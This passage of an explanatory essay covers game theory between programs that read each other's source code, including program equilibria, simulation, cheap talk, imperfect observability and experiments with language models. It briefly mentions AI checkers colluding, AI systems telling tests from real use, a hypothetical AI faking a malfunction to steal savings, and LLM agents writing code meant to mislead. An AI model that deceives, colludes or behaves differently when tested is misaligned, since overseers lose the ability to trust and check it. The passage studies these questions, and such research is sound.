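DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program called ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, which simulates the other programs and proves its player's type if they would disclose theirs and play their part. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it has a small probability ε of disclosing and cooperating without simulating the others first.

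Private information makes this harder than in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A program can't play its part of an agreement that depends on everyone's types until it has those types, so it can't cooperate at random when the others might have disclosed nothing to it. The programs therefore share their random numbers, so that all copies of a program stop checking together. Sharing also guarantees that play ends even with three or more players, when each simulation starts several others. The programs can't access their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program that could might keep to the agreement when simulated and break it in the real game.

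Because the program occasionally cooperates unconditionally, a player can gain by deviating, but by at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01, that is about 2% of u. The program will also occasionally punish a player who would have cooperated.

None of this helps if Bill can read Rose's private information in the code of her device. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent can show the code for its strategy without showing the code for its private information. They also describe a sealed box in which copies of the agents read each other's full code. The copies report only what the devices decide to do and disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. The agents have to trust the box, but they don't need a mediator to make decisions for them.

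### What has to stay visible

DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the players' types but not their commitments, since each device can identify the exact device it faces. Duclaux and colleagues partly hide the commitments as well. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the text of the opponent's program. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. It depends on the program the opponent did submit, but several programs may produce the same belief.

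Suppose Bill's program can read all but one line of Rose's. If she can rewrite the hidden line to make her program keep her cap, he can't safely cooperate, because his program couldn't detect the change. Duclaux and colleagues call such a change an undetectable deviation. Let b(p) be the belief that Bill's program receives when Rose submits p. She has undetectable deviations if, for every program p she could submit, every belief μ her program could receive and every action x, there is a program q such that b(q) = b(p) and q plays x when it receives μ.

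They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomises over programs, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

To prove this, take a pure program equilibrium in which Rose's program plays a and Bill's plays a′. Suppose some other action x would earn her more against a′. Her program receives some belief μ about Bill's. She can replace her program with one that plays x on receiving μ and looks the same to Bill's program. His program gets the same input, so it still plays a′ and she earns more, which means the original pair wasn't an equilibrium. So a must be a best reply to a′, and by the same argument a′ is a best reply to a. For the other direction, take a pure Nash equilibrium and let each user submit a program that always plays its part. Neither user can change what the other's program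 does, so neither gains by switching.

In the cap game, both players keep their caps in every pure equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetectably. If Rose can, she keeps her cap because that is always her best reply. Bill can guarantee himself 0 by submitting DefectBot, so he won't give his cap to someone who keeps hers.

This suggests that Rose can black out the lines that give her reservation price for the boat or say which door has no alarm, as long as nothing she could write in those lines would change whether she gives her cap. The hard part is convincing Bill of this, since a line that looks like a price could also make the program defect on certain days.

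Letting Bill test the program instead doesn't solve the problem. Duclaux and colleagues note that if he sees only how it behaves on a set of test inputs, Rose can change what it does on all the others. Tests deter her only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. People who test AI systems also worry that a system may be able to distinguish tests from real use.

The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation when Rose's changes are detectable. Bill's program still has to respond to them in the right way.

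### A threshold for cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations to find out how much transparency cooperation needs. They used the cap game's payoffs and a library of eight programs. Four of the programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four decide by simulating what the opponent would do against simple programs such as CooperateBot.

To work with beliefs, each program has a caution level between 0 and 1. It adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. Suppose DupocBot believes there is a 50% chance that its opponent is DupocBot, a 35% chance that it is CooperateBot and a 15% chance that it is DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 0.85, so it cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. Cooperating makes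 it exploitable, because the opponent may turn out to be DefectBot.

Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. It is 0 if the signal carries no information about the opponent and 1 if it identifies the opponent. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. The simulations used two kinds of belief, one in which programs with similar behaviour are confused with each other and one in which programs with similar code are.

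At a caution of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium. The table shows the lowest transparency at which this happened for each caution level:

| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs based on behaviour** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
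| **Beliefs based on code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Above the threshold, every population ended up cooperating fully, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. No population below the threshold reached full cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of transparency, populations cycled without settling, with mutual cooperation about a fifth of the time.

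These thresholds are less informative than they look. Each program switches from defecting to cooperating when a sum passes a fixed cut-off, so sudden jumps are unsurprising. The result at a caution of 1 follows almost directly from the design. Unless transparency is complete, every belief assigns some probability to all eight programs, including DefectBot, so a program like DupocBot that requires certainty can never cooperate.

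The beliefs also contain more information than the programs use. In both families, the most likely opponent is always the one that was submitted, so a program that always picked the most likely candidate would identify its opponent at any transparency above zero. The thresholds mostly show how much information these eight cautious programs need, and a different library could need much less.

The figures above assume that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs against two of the simulating programs. Whether it finds them depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If it does, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim a single threshold in that case.

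Rose can't use the table to decide how much to reveal, because in this model a designer sets the transparency for both players. Duclaux and colleagues are thinking of AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation there would be collusion, and the designer would want to prevent it. If Rose could set the level herself and had a weakness to protect, she would want to stop just above the threshold, but she would also have to know how cautious Bill's program was.

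### A single number

Two players can cooperate with far less information than the full text of each other's programs. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, each player's program receives only one number, which measures how differently the two programs make the decision. The number might come from a mediator, or the players might have evidence that their programs come from the same code base.

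In the main example, each user picks a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two users' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. The payoffs are those of the cap game with 1 added to each, so the same reasoning applies to Rose and Bill.

If both choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and both always cooperate. Suppose Rose lowers hers by a small amount d. The distance rises to d, so her program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and Bill's with probability 1 − d. She gains 3 whenever he gives his cap and loses 1 whenever she gives hers, so she expects

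3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 2 − d,

which is less than the 2 she had before. She can't make her program greedier without also making it look less like his, and the lost cooperation costs her more than she saves. Both users choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

Whether cheating pays depends on what the number measures. If it reflected only a fraction k of the change in Rose's threshold, she would expect 2 + (1 − 2k)d, and cheating would pay whenever k was below ½. A measure of overall likeness between two long programs could easily be that insensitive, because Rose might need to change only one line to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the number doesn't depend on the programs at all, the equilibria are those of the original game.

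With a suitable measure, one number, even one that is always 0 or 1, can support any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax value, just as full access to the code can. More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which helps with the problem of choosing between equilibria. In the threshold example, all the equilibria treat the two players alike, so the deal that gives Bill 2.5 and Rose 0.5 isn't available. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of symmetric games. Under a few conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. The players could still get stuck at a lower level of cooperation. For example, if both choose a threshold of ½, each cooperates half the time, and neither gains by changing.

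Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play such games, with the two networks taking turns to learn the best reply to each other. Networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect. Those first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to make the best reply to random opponents then reached partly cooperative equilibria.

A single number gives Bill little to exploit unless he can keep asking for new ones. Suppose there is no noise and he can try different thresholds against Rose's program before play. If he tries 0.5 and sees a distance of 0.3, her threshold is either 0.2 or 0.8. If he then tries 0.7 and sees 0.1, he knows it is 0.8.

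## Whether the opponent will read and understand the code

Rose gains by showing Bill her program only if it changes what he does. A truthful disclosure can easily fail to do this. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), one player moves first and judges each move by the worst outcome that could follow it. The other player reveals how they will respond to one of those moves. This can change the first player's choice only if it rules out the worst outcome of that move.

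Bill can't use a program to rule out any of the agent's possible actions unless he has read and understood it. Reading also takes time and effort, so a payoff maximiser will read the program only if it expects the benefit to outweigh them.

### What no reader can predict

No method can take any program and tell Bill whether it will cooperate. Suppose he had Forecaster, a program that always finishes and supposedly gets every case right. Rose could write a program that feeds its own text to Forecaster and then does the opposite of what Forecaster predicts. Forecaster would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave. Alan Turing used much the same argument in 1936 on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

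Time limits don't remove the difficulty. If every program must answer within ten seconds, Bill himself can run Rose's program for ten seconds to see what it does. But his own program has the same limit, so it can't do this and still have time to respond.

Proof searches can also miss true statements about what a program will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. So AntiBot defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer shows that it will.

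This can hurt a user whose program is friendly to its opponent. CupodTrollBot, from the same paper, defects if its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's and cooperates with everyone else. It checks this by searching for a proof of up to k characters. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which means proving that another search of the same length will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects, and CupodTrollBot's user gets −1 even though CupodTrollBot cooperated.

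These results rule out a method that works on every program, but Rose needs Bill to understand only one, which she writes herself. She can keep it short and leave out loops. She can also look for the proof herself and attach it, since checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one.

### Searching and simulating

DupocBot avoids the halting problem by searching only for proofs of up to k characters, but the search would still take far too long in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are almost 10¹⁷ strings of just ten characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what each of their proof-based programs would do instead of running it. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of proofs and supporting theory.

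Simulation is simpler because Bill's program doesn't have to analyse Rose's code. It runs her program with its own source code as input and checks the output. But if Rose's program does the same, each simulation starts another and the chain never ends.

Oesterheld's 2019 remedy is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each new simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both users get 2.

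If Bill submits this program, Rose can't do better by submitting something greedier. Say her program cooperates with probability y when it meets his. His then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y. She gains 3 when he gives his cap and loses 1 when she gives hers, so she expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)y) − y = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y.

When ε is below ⅔, her payoff is highest at y = 1, where it is 2. With the remedy, Bill does slightly worse against DefectBot, because he gives his cap away one time in twenty.

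### When reading has a price

If only one player simulates, there is no endless chain of simulations, but that player may have to pay to simulate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example. Alice could hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she doesn't hire the AI.

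Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can now hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it is going to do. The example assumes that the AI can't behave differently in the sandbox. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
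| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bobble were sure to cooperate, Alice would trust it blindly to save the $7,000 cost of simulating it, and Bobble would then do better to rob her. Both therefore randomise in the cooperative equilibrium. Bobble defects 7% of the time, so simulating saves Alice an average of $7,000, the same as it costs. She simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating. Alice averages $16,250.

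Alice has to simulate five times in six to keep Bobble indifferent, whatever the price of simulation. A lower price makes Bobble defect less often, only 1% of the time if the price is $1,000. Bobble averages $25,000 at any price up to $20,000, and above that Alice walks out. So Bobble has a strong reason to get the price below $20,000 but little reason to make its code easier to read after that.

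In another equilibrium, Bobble always defects and Alice walks out without simulating. Bobble could remove this equilibrium by paying Alice slightly more than the simulation costs. She would then always simulate, and Bobble would always cooperate.

Even a tiny price for seeing the first player's move can make committing first worthless. Várdy studied this in 2004, and later wrote about it with Morgan. In the quantity game with Rose as the leader, she produces 6, Bill sees this and produces 3, and she earns 18. Now suppose Bill has to pay a penny to see her output. If he is certain that she will produce 6, he has no reason to look, so he keeps his penny and produces 3. But if he isn't looking, Rose can earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 instead, and Bill can work this out too. The only equilibrium in which neither of them randomises is the one where both produce 4, as if Bill couldn't see her output.

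Alice does better than this because Bobble is slightly unpredictable, which gives her a reason to check what it will do. It also matters that she learns exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers programs that randomise in a way the simulator can't predict, so simulation reveals only the probabilities of their actions.

In the cap game, even a small fee for reading the program can prevent cooperation. Suppose Bill has to give or keep his cap before Rose's program acts, and he can pay to read the program first. If he gives his cap, the program gives Rose's with probability x. Once he has read it, he gives his cap whenever x is above ⅓, so Rose sets x barely above ⅓, and he gains too little from giving his cap to cover the fee. He foresees this and doesn't read, so Rose has no reason to write a program that ever gives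 her cap, and they both keep their caps.

Rose could solve the problem by paying the fee herself, since she stands to gain almost 2⅔. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* suggests that a player who wants others to trust his robot might subsidise the cost of simulating it or make it easier to understand.

### When the reader would rather not read

As in Chicken, Bill might refuse to read Rose's program even if it costs him nothing. Kovařík and colleagues give another example (Rose's payoff first):

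| | Bill goes up | Bill goes down |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose goes left** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Rose goes right** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Bill can't read Rose's program, she goes left, which is better for her whatever he does, and he goes down and gets 2. If she knows that he will read it, she goes right, he goes up, and he gets only 1. So he would prefer to be unable to read it, or at least to convince her that he won't.

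Being able to read the opponent's code can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people could start a business that would earn them 100 each. The second partner would then lock up the profits with a four-letter password. The first partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison, so they go into business and nobody steals anything. If the first partner could easily simulate the second and learn the password, the second would foresee this and turn down the business, and neither would earn the 100.

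### Clear code and obscure code

An agent that wants its opponent to respond to its program has good reason to write the program clearly. If Bill submits DupocBot, it will defect against any program it can't analyse, just as it defects against DefectBot. Alice will refuse to deal with the AI if reading its code costs more than $20,000, even if the AI would have served her well.

Obscure code also helps in two other situations. In a game like matching pennies, Bill would use anything he learned against Rose, so she benefits if reading her code takes more effort than his possible winnings are worth. Obscurity can also help against an opponent that cooperates by default, as CupodBot does. A user could add pages of pointless calculation to DefectBot's one instruction, and would get a payoff of 3 if the proof that the program defects became too long for CupodBot's limit.

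Bill should therefore be suspicious of code that is harder to read than it needs to be. But he can't treat every obscure program as a trap, since the user of a trained neural network, for example, may have no clearer version to offer.

### A tournament with visible source code

Duclaux and colleagues took some of the programs in their libraries from a tournament that an online forum ran in 2013. All 21 entries were written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program, with the other's source code as input and ten seconds to answer. The organiser offered half a bitcoin to the winner.

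The top three programs all ignored the source code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Luck played a large part, since three programs that simply cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28. One participant later reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly defects | 39 | 35.0 |
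| Random, even odds | 38 | 32.0 |
| Random, even odds (another entry) | 36 | 32.5 |
| Checks its opponent, but defected against everyone in the original run | 34 | 36.2 |
| Waits nine seconds, then defects against all but simple cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| CooperateBot | 24 | 26.1 |

Two programs that defected against almost everyone score highest once luck averages out. The nine-second wait was meant to hurt programs that read their opponents' code. Its author reasoned that any program that simulated his twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The wait added nothing to his own score, so a pure payoff maximiser would have had no reason to use it, but lowering rivals' scores could help in a contest with a single prize.

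The tournament is weak evidence that reading code doesn't help in general. Several entrants had little experience with Lisp, and the elaborate programs seem to have been designed to play against other elaborate programs, though many entries were simple. Still, it shows that an opponent who receives the code may not use it. Simulation also reveals little about what a program that chooses at random will do, and cooperating with such a program doesn't make it more likely to cooperate.

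Programs that read each other did far better in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, largely because of DupocBot. With full transparency, each player uses DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium of their eight programs. But the researchers had worked out the result of each pairing beforehand, so their programs didn't have to spend time on proof searches. The 2013 entrants' programs had to read their opponents' code themselves, within ten seconds.

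### Learning agents

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) tested pairs of agents that play the same game repeatedly and learn by adjusting after each round. Each agent can see how the other makes its decisions. To stop them from predicting each other endlessly, Hutter required each agent to ignore its opponent with probability at least ε, much as in Oesterheld's remedy. The agents used two existing learning algorithms, LOLA and SOS, which account for how the opponent learns.

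In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents robustly learned to cooperate. They had much more trouble in Chicken, where each pushed for the outcome it preferred and sometimes both ended up with the worst result. Being able to read each other didn't help them agree on who should give way.

### Language models that read code

Large language models can read a program without running it or searching for a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public code library. A model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked the predictions by running each strategy.

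Names such as "TitForTat" would reveal the strategy, so the researchers also tested the code with comments removed and class names masked, and with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 87.6% right on the original code, 88.0% with class names masked and 84.2% with every name replaced. Weaker models improved a great deal when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Strategies that use random choices were harder to predict.

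Meaningless names are a mild form of obfuscation, because they leave the program's structure intact. The question was also easier than the one Rose and Bill face. It concerned an opponent that always cooperates, whereas Bill needs to know what Rose's program will do when it reads his.

An error rate of 12% would still be low enough for cooperation if the errors were random. Suppose Bill gives his cap when a model predicts that Rose's program will give hers in return. Rose would average 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 with a program that does give her cap in return, and 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 with one that always keeps it. But Rose can test programs on the same model before choosing one. If she finds a defecting program that the model always gets wrong, she gets 3 every time. The 239 strategies weren't written to fool a language model, so the scores don't show how easy such a program is to find.

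### Payoff maximisers, cooperators and deceivers

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play for them. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Before writing its next program, an agent could study its opponent's last one and the results so far. The researchers gave the agents one of three aims: to maximise their payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

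The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gets one point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two if the opponent takes one, so cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead the reader, as judged by a language model. This gained them little, and they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The cooperative agents wrote mostly defensive programs and lost only moderate amounts to the other two types. All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent.

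The programs read the opponent's code mostly at the first stage, and much less of their own code dealt with it after that. The agents still paid attention to each other, since only 9.9% of the programs at later stages showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the agents now did the reading themselves between stages and wrote programs that responded to moves. Rose and Bill couldn't do this in a single meeting.

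To see which type would prevail in the long run, the researchers simulated populations as Duclaux and colleagues did. In the Coin Game, pure payoff maximisers took over from every starting point. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on all cooperative or all deceptive agents, depending on where it started. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents do well there because simple programs that copy the opponent's last move are easy to write and hard to exploit, while the Coin Game needs more complicated code. These results come from one model and ten matches per pairing, so small differences in average payoff could have changed the outcome.

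Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's agents as failing to reach cooperative equilibria. This matches Hutter's reported results for Chicken but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Newer tests

More capable models have since replaced all those in that study, so its scores probably understate how well a current model reads code and how well it could write code to mislead a reader.

In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model writes programs to beat a target program over five rounds of 30 games each, while the target's code stays the same. The model sees either the rules alone, the target's real source code, or a reconstruction of the code based on the target's behaviour. Comparing the first two conditions measures how much revealing a program's code hurts it when the opponent only wants to beat it. The third condition tests whether hiding the code would protect the program, since an opponent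 who has watched it play doesn't need the source if the reconstruction is good enough.

An opponent might also respond to a summary instead of the code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Most of the models never cooperated at 0%, cooperated steadily more often as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100%. Each cooperation rate comes from only ten answers, and the models had no way to check the score. But a single number takes almost no effort to read, so a summary could reach an opponent who wouldn't make the effort to read the code.

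In nearly all of this work, the experimenters decide what each side sees. The 2013 tournament gave every program its opponent's text, Hutter made the agents transparent, and *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) also assumes mutual transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner name perfect transparency as a limitation of their study. *RevengeBench* varies what the challenger sees, but the target does not control this. No published experiment seems to have let players choose whether to show or hide their programs, so the prediction that payoff maximisers would show them in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma and hide them in a game like matching pennies remains untested.

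## Whether the revealed code can be believed

Tennenholtz's computer runs the same file that it lets the other program read, and the organiser of the 2013 tournament likewise ran the same code that the other entries could read. Without such an arrangement, Rose supplies the text that Bill reads and can run a different program, and she would most like him to read CliqueBot while she runs DefectBot.

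### Code as cheap talk

If Bill believes the text and submits CliqueBot too, she gets 3 and he gets −1.

Showing an opponent another agent's code is easy. In the Python listings of Critch and colleagues, each agent carries its source code as attached text. The function that plays the game runs the agent itself but passes the attached text to the opponent, so a programmer could attach CooperateBot's source code to DefectBot. Critch and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attached text is a valid copy of the agent's code.

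Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and doesn't bind the sender. Let q(t) be the probability that Bill gives his cap after Rose shows him the text t. She gains 3 if he gives his cap and loses 1 if she gives hers, so she expects 3q(t) − 1 from giving and 3q(t) from keeping. Keeping earns her 1 more whichever text she has shown. Her best plan is to show the text that makes q(t) highest and then keep her cap. Bill can work this out, so he keeps his cap after every text, and both get 0. In Duclaux and colleagues' terms, all of Rose's deviations are undetectable here, because the text Bill's program reads doesn't depend on the program she runs.

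A few honest people wouldn't be enough to make the exchange work. Suppose Bill thinks that a share v of the people who show CliqueBot also run it. He then expects 3v − 1 from running it himself, which is more than 0 when v is above ⅓. But he expects 3v from showing CliqueBot and running DefectBot, so he cheats as well.

Checking the code helps even if the check is far from perfect. Suppose Bill runs CliqueBot, and a check catches a false text with probability d before the programs act. If it catches Rose, Bill's program defects and she gets 0. She expects 3(1 − d) from cheating and 2 from honesty, so honesty is better for her if the check catches more than one false text in three. If she could get 20 by cheating instead of 3, the check would have to catch more than nine in ten.

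### What has to hold

For Bill to rely on Rose's code, five things have to be true:

1. The text he reads is the text that runs.
2. Her program reads his real program. Rose could run a genuine CliqueBot and feed it DefectBot's text, and it would defect.
3. The program controls the cap. If it prints "give" while Rose is holding the cap, she can still keep it.
4. Nobody can replace the program between the exchange and the action.
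5. Neither player can wait to see the other's code and then rewrite their own.

Late rewriting does little harm if Rose has fixed CliqueBot, since Bill's best reply is to copy it. It does more harm when the players want to draw lots. Suppose they are playing Chicken and use the joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues to decide who goes straight. Rose goes straight if the fractional part of the sum of their two numbers is below ½, and Bill does otherwise. Each player then averages 2.5. But if Bill sees that Rose's number is 0.3, he can write 0.4 into his own device, making the result 0.7. He then goes straight and gets 4, while she gets 1.

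Cryptographers have a standard remedy. Each player first publishes a fingerprint of their program, a short string that a formula computes from the text. With a good formula, nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint in any realistic amount of time. The players show their texts only after both fingerprints are out, and each checks the other's text against its fingerprint. (The text should include some random characters, or the other player could guess it and test the guess.)

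Bill can still read Rose's text and then refuse to show his own. In Chicken he gains nothing by this if her device goes straight whenever he refuses, because he then gets at most 1, the same as if he had lost the draw. But if her text contains a secret, he learns it without giving anything in return.

### Public and private contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem with hired agents instead of programs. Say Rose and Bill each hire an agent to bring the caps to the meeting. Rose's contract pays her agent a bonus for giving her cap if Bill's agent gives his, and for keeping it otherwise. Bill's contract has the same terms with the roles swapped, and both agents can read both contracts. Both agents giving is then an equilibrium. If Bill instead publishes a contract that rewards keeping, Rose's agent expects Bill's agent to keep his cap and so keeps Rose's, which leaves Bill with 0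 instead of 2.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied this kind of delegation in *Observable Contracts*. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits them with a partial folk theorem for one-shot games played through delegates. Public contracts can thus partly replace the readable programs in Tennenholtz's theorem. They don't guarantee cooperation, though. In the cap example, both agents also earn their bonuses if both keep.

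Suppose the contracts are private. Bill can pay his agent a little to keep the cap without Rose's agent knowing. Rose can do the same, so both end up with roughly 0. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asks whether a contract that outsiders can't observe can commit the player who signs it. He argues that it can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating an agent and sharing risk, and that employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

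Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. A contract may then commit the agent as a side effect of terms the employer needed anyway. For example, a firm that can't watch its salespeople may pay them a commission on turnover. They will cut prices to win orders, and a rival can count on this without seeing the contract. Code can work the same way. If Rose uses a popular trading program because writing her own would cost far more than she could gain by cheating, Bill has some reason to believe that she runs it, even without proof.

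Katz also briefly considers renegotiation. An opponent has little reason to rely on a published contract if Rose can later sign a different one privately with her agent.

### A slightly blurred view

Suppose Rose can't forge anything, but Bill occasionally misreads what she has done. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that even a slight chance of a misreading eliminates the advantage of committing first.

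Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically. Each player chooses S or C, after Stackelberg and his fellow economist Cournot. Rose is the leader and her payoff comes first:

| | Bill plays S | Bill plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Rose plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose simultaneously, Rose plays C because it earns her 1 more than S whatever Bill does. Bill's best reply is C, and both get 4. If Bill sees her move before choosing his own, his best reply is to match it, so she plays S and gets 5.

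Now suppose Bill sees the right letter only 99% of the time. If he is certain that Rose will play S and then sees a C, he will assume the C is an error and play S anyway. But if he plays S whatever he sees, Rose does better to play C and get 6. So she can't play S for certain in equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for both to play C, as if Bill had seen nothing.

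Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. If the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, Rose plays S 99% of the time. Bill plays S whenever he sees an S, and about 49% of the time when he sees a C. Her average payoff is 4.99. Bill can't dismiss a C as an error because Rose sometimes does play C, and a C he sees is equally likely to be true or false.

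Turocy finds a third equilibrium, in which Rose rarely plays S. He also finds that the equilibrium in which she plays S with high probability exists as long as Bill's view is at least 75% accurate. Van Damme and Hurkens support their preferred equilibrium by showing that a theory of how players choose among equilibria selects it.

A similar result holds in many larger games. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, leaving aside games with special payoffs, small noise approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) gives an exception, in which the leader can act only after buying an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. The mixed equilibria then don't come close to the outcome with perfect observation.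 Rose might be in a similar position if only one company sold the means of proving her code.

The cap game has the same problem when only Rose shows a program. Suppose Bill gives or keeps his cap in front of her, and she runs either DefectBot or a program that gives her cap if he gave his. He misidentifies her program 1% of the time. If he were certain she ran the conditional program, he would ignore any sign of DefectBot, so she would run DefectBot. In the mixed equilibrium that corresponds to van Damme and Hurkens' reply, she runs DefectBot about 2% of the time. Bill gives his cap whenever her program looks conditional to him, and about 66% of the time when it looks like DefectBot. Rose averages 1.99 and Bill 1.94, so both lose very little.

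Two programs that read each other don't need to randomise. Suppose each CliqueBot misjudges whether the texts match one time in a hundred. Two CliqueBots then earn their users 1.98 each on average. Even if Bill is certain that Rose has submitted CliqueBot, he can't remove the comparison from his own program without changing its text. Her program would detect the change 99 times in a hundred, so he would get at most 0.03 on average. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium for error rates up to 40%. Bagwell's argument requires a follower who can privately stop responding to what he sees, but here the other program can detect whether he has stopped.

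### The dispute in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as his example. If both players chose S, the leader got 4.80 Deutschmarks and the follower got 2.40. If both chose C, the leader got 3.20 and the follower got 4.80.

In the main sessions, 120 economics students played in three groups of 40, with error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. Half of each group were leaders. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy games, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower replied before opening the envelope.

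If Bagwell's equilibrium described how people play, leaders in the noisy games should have learned to play C. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders played S instead:

| Error rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

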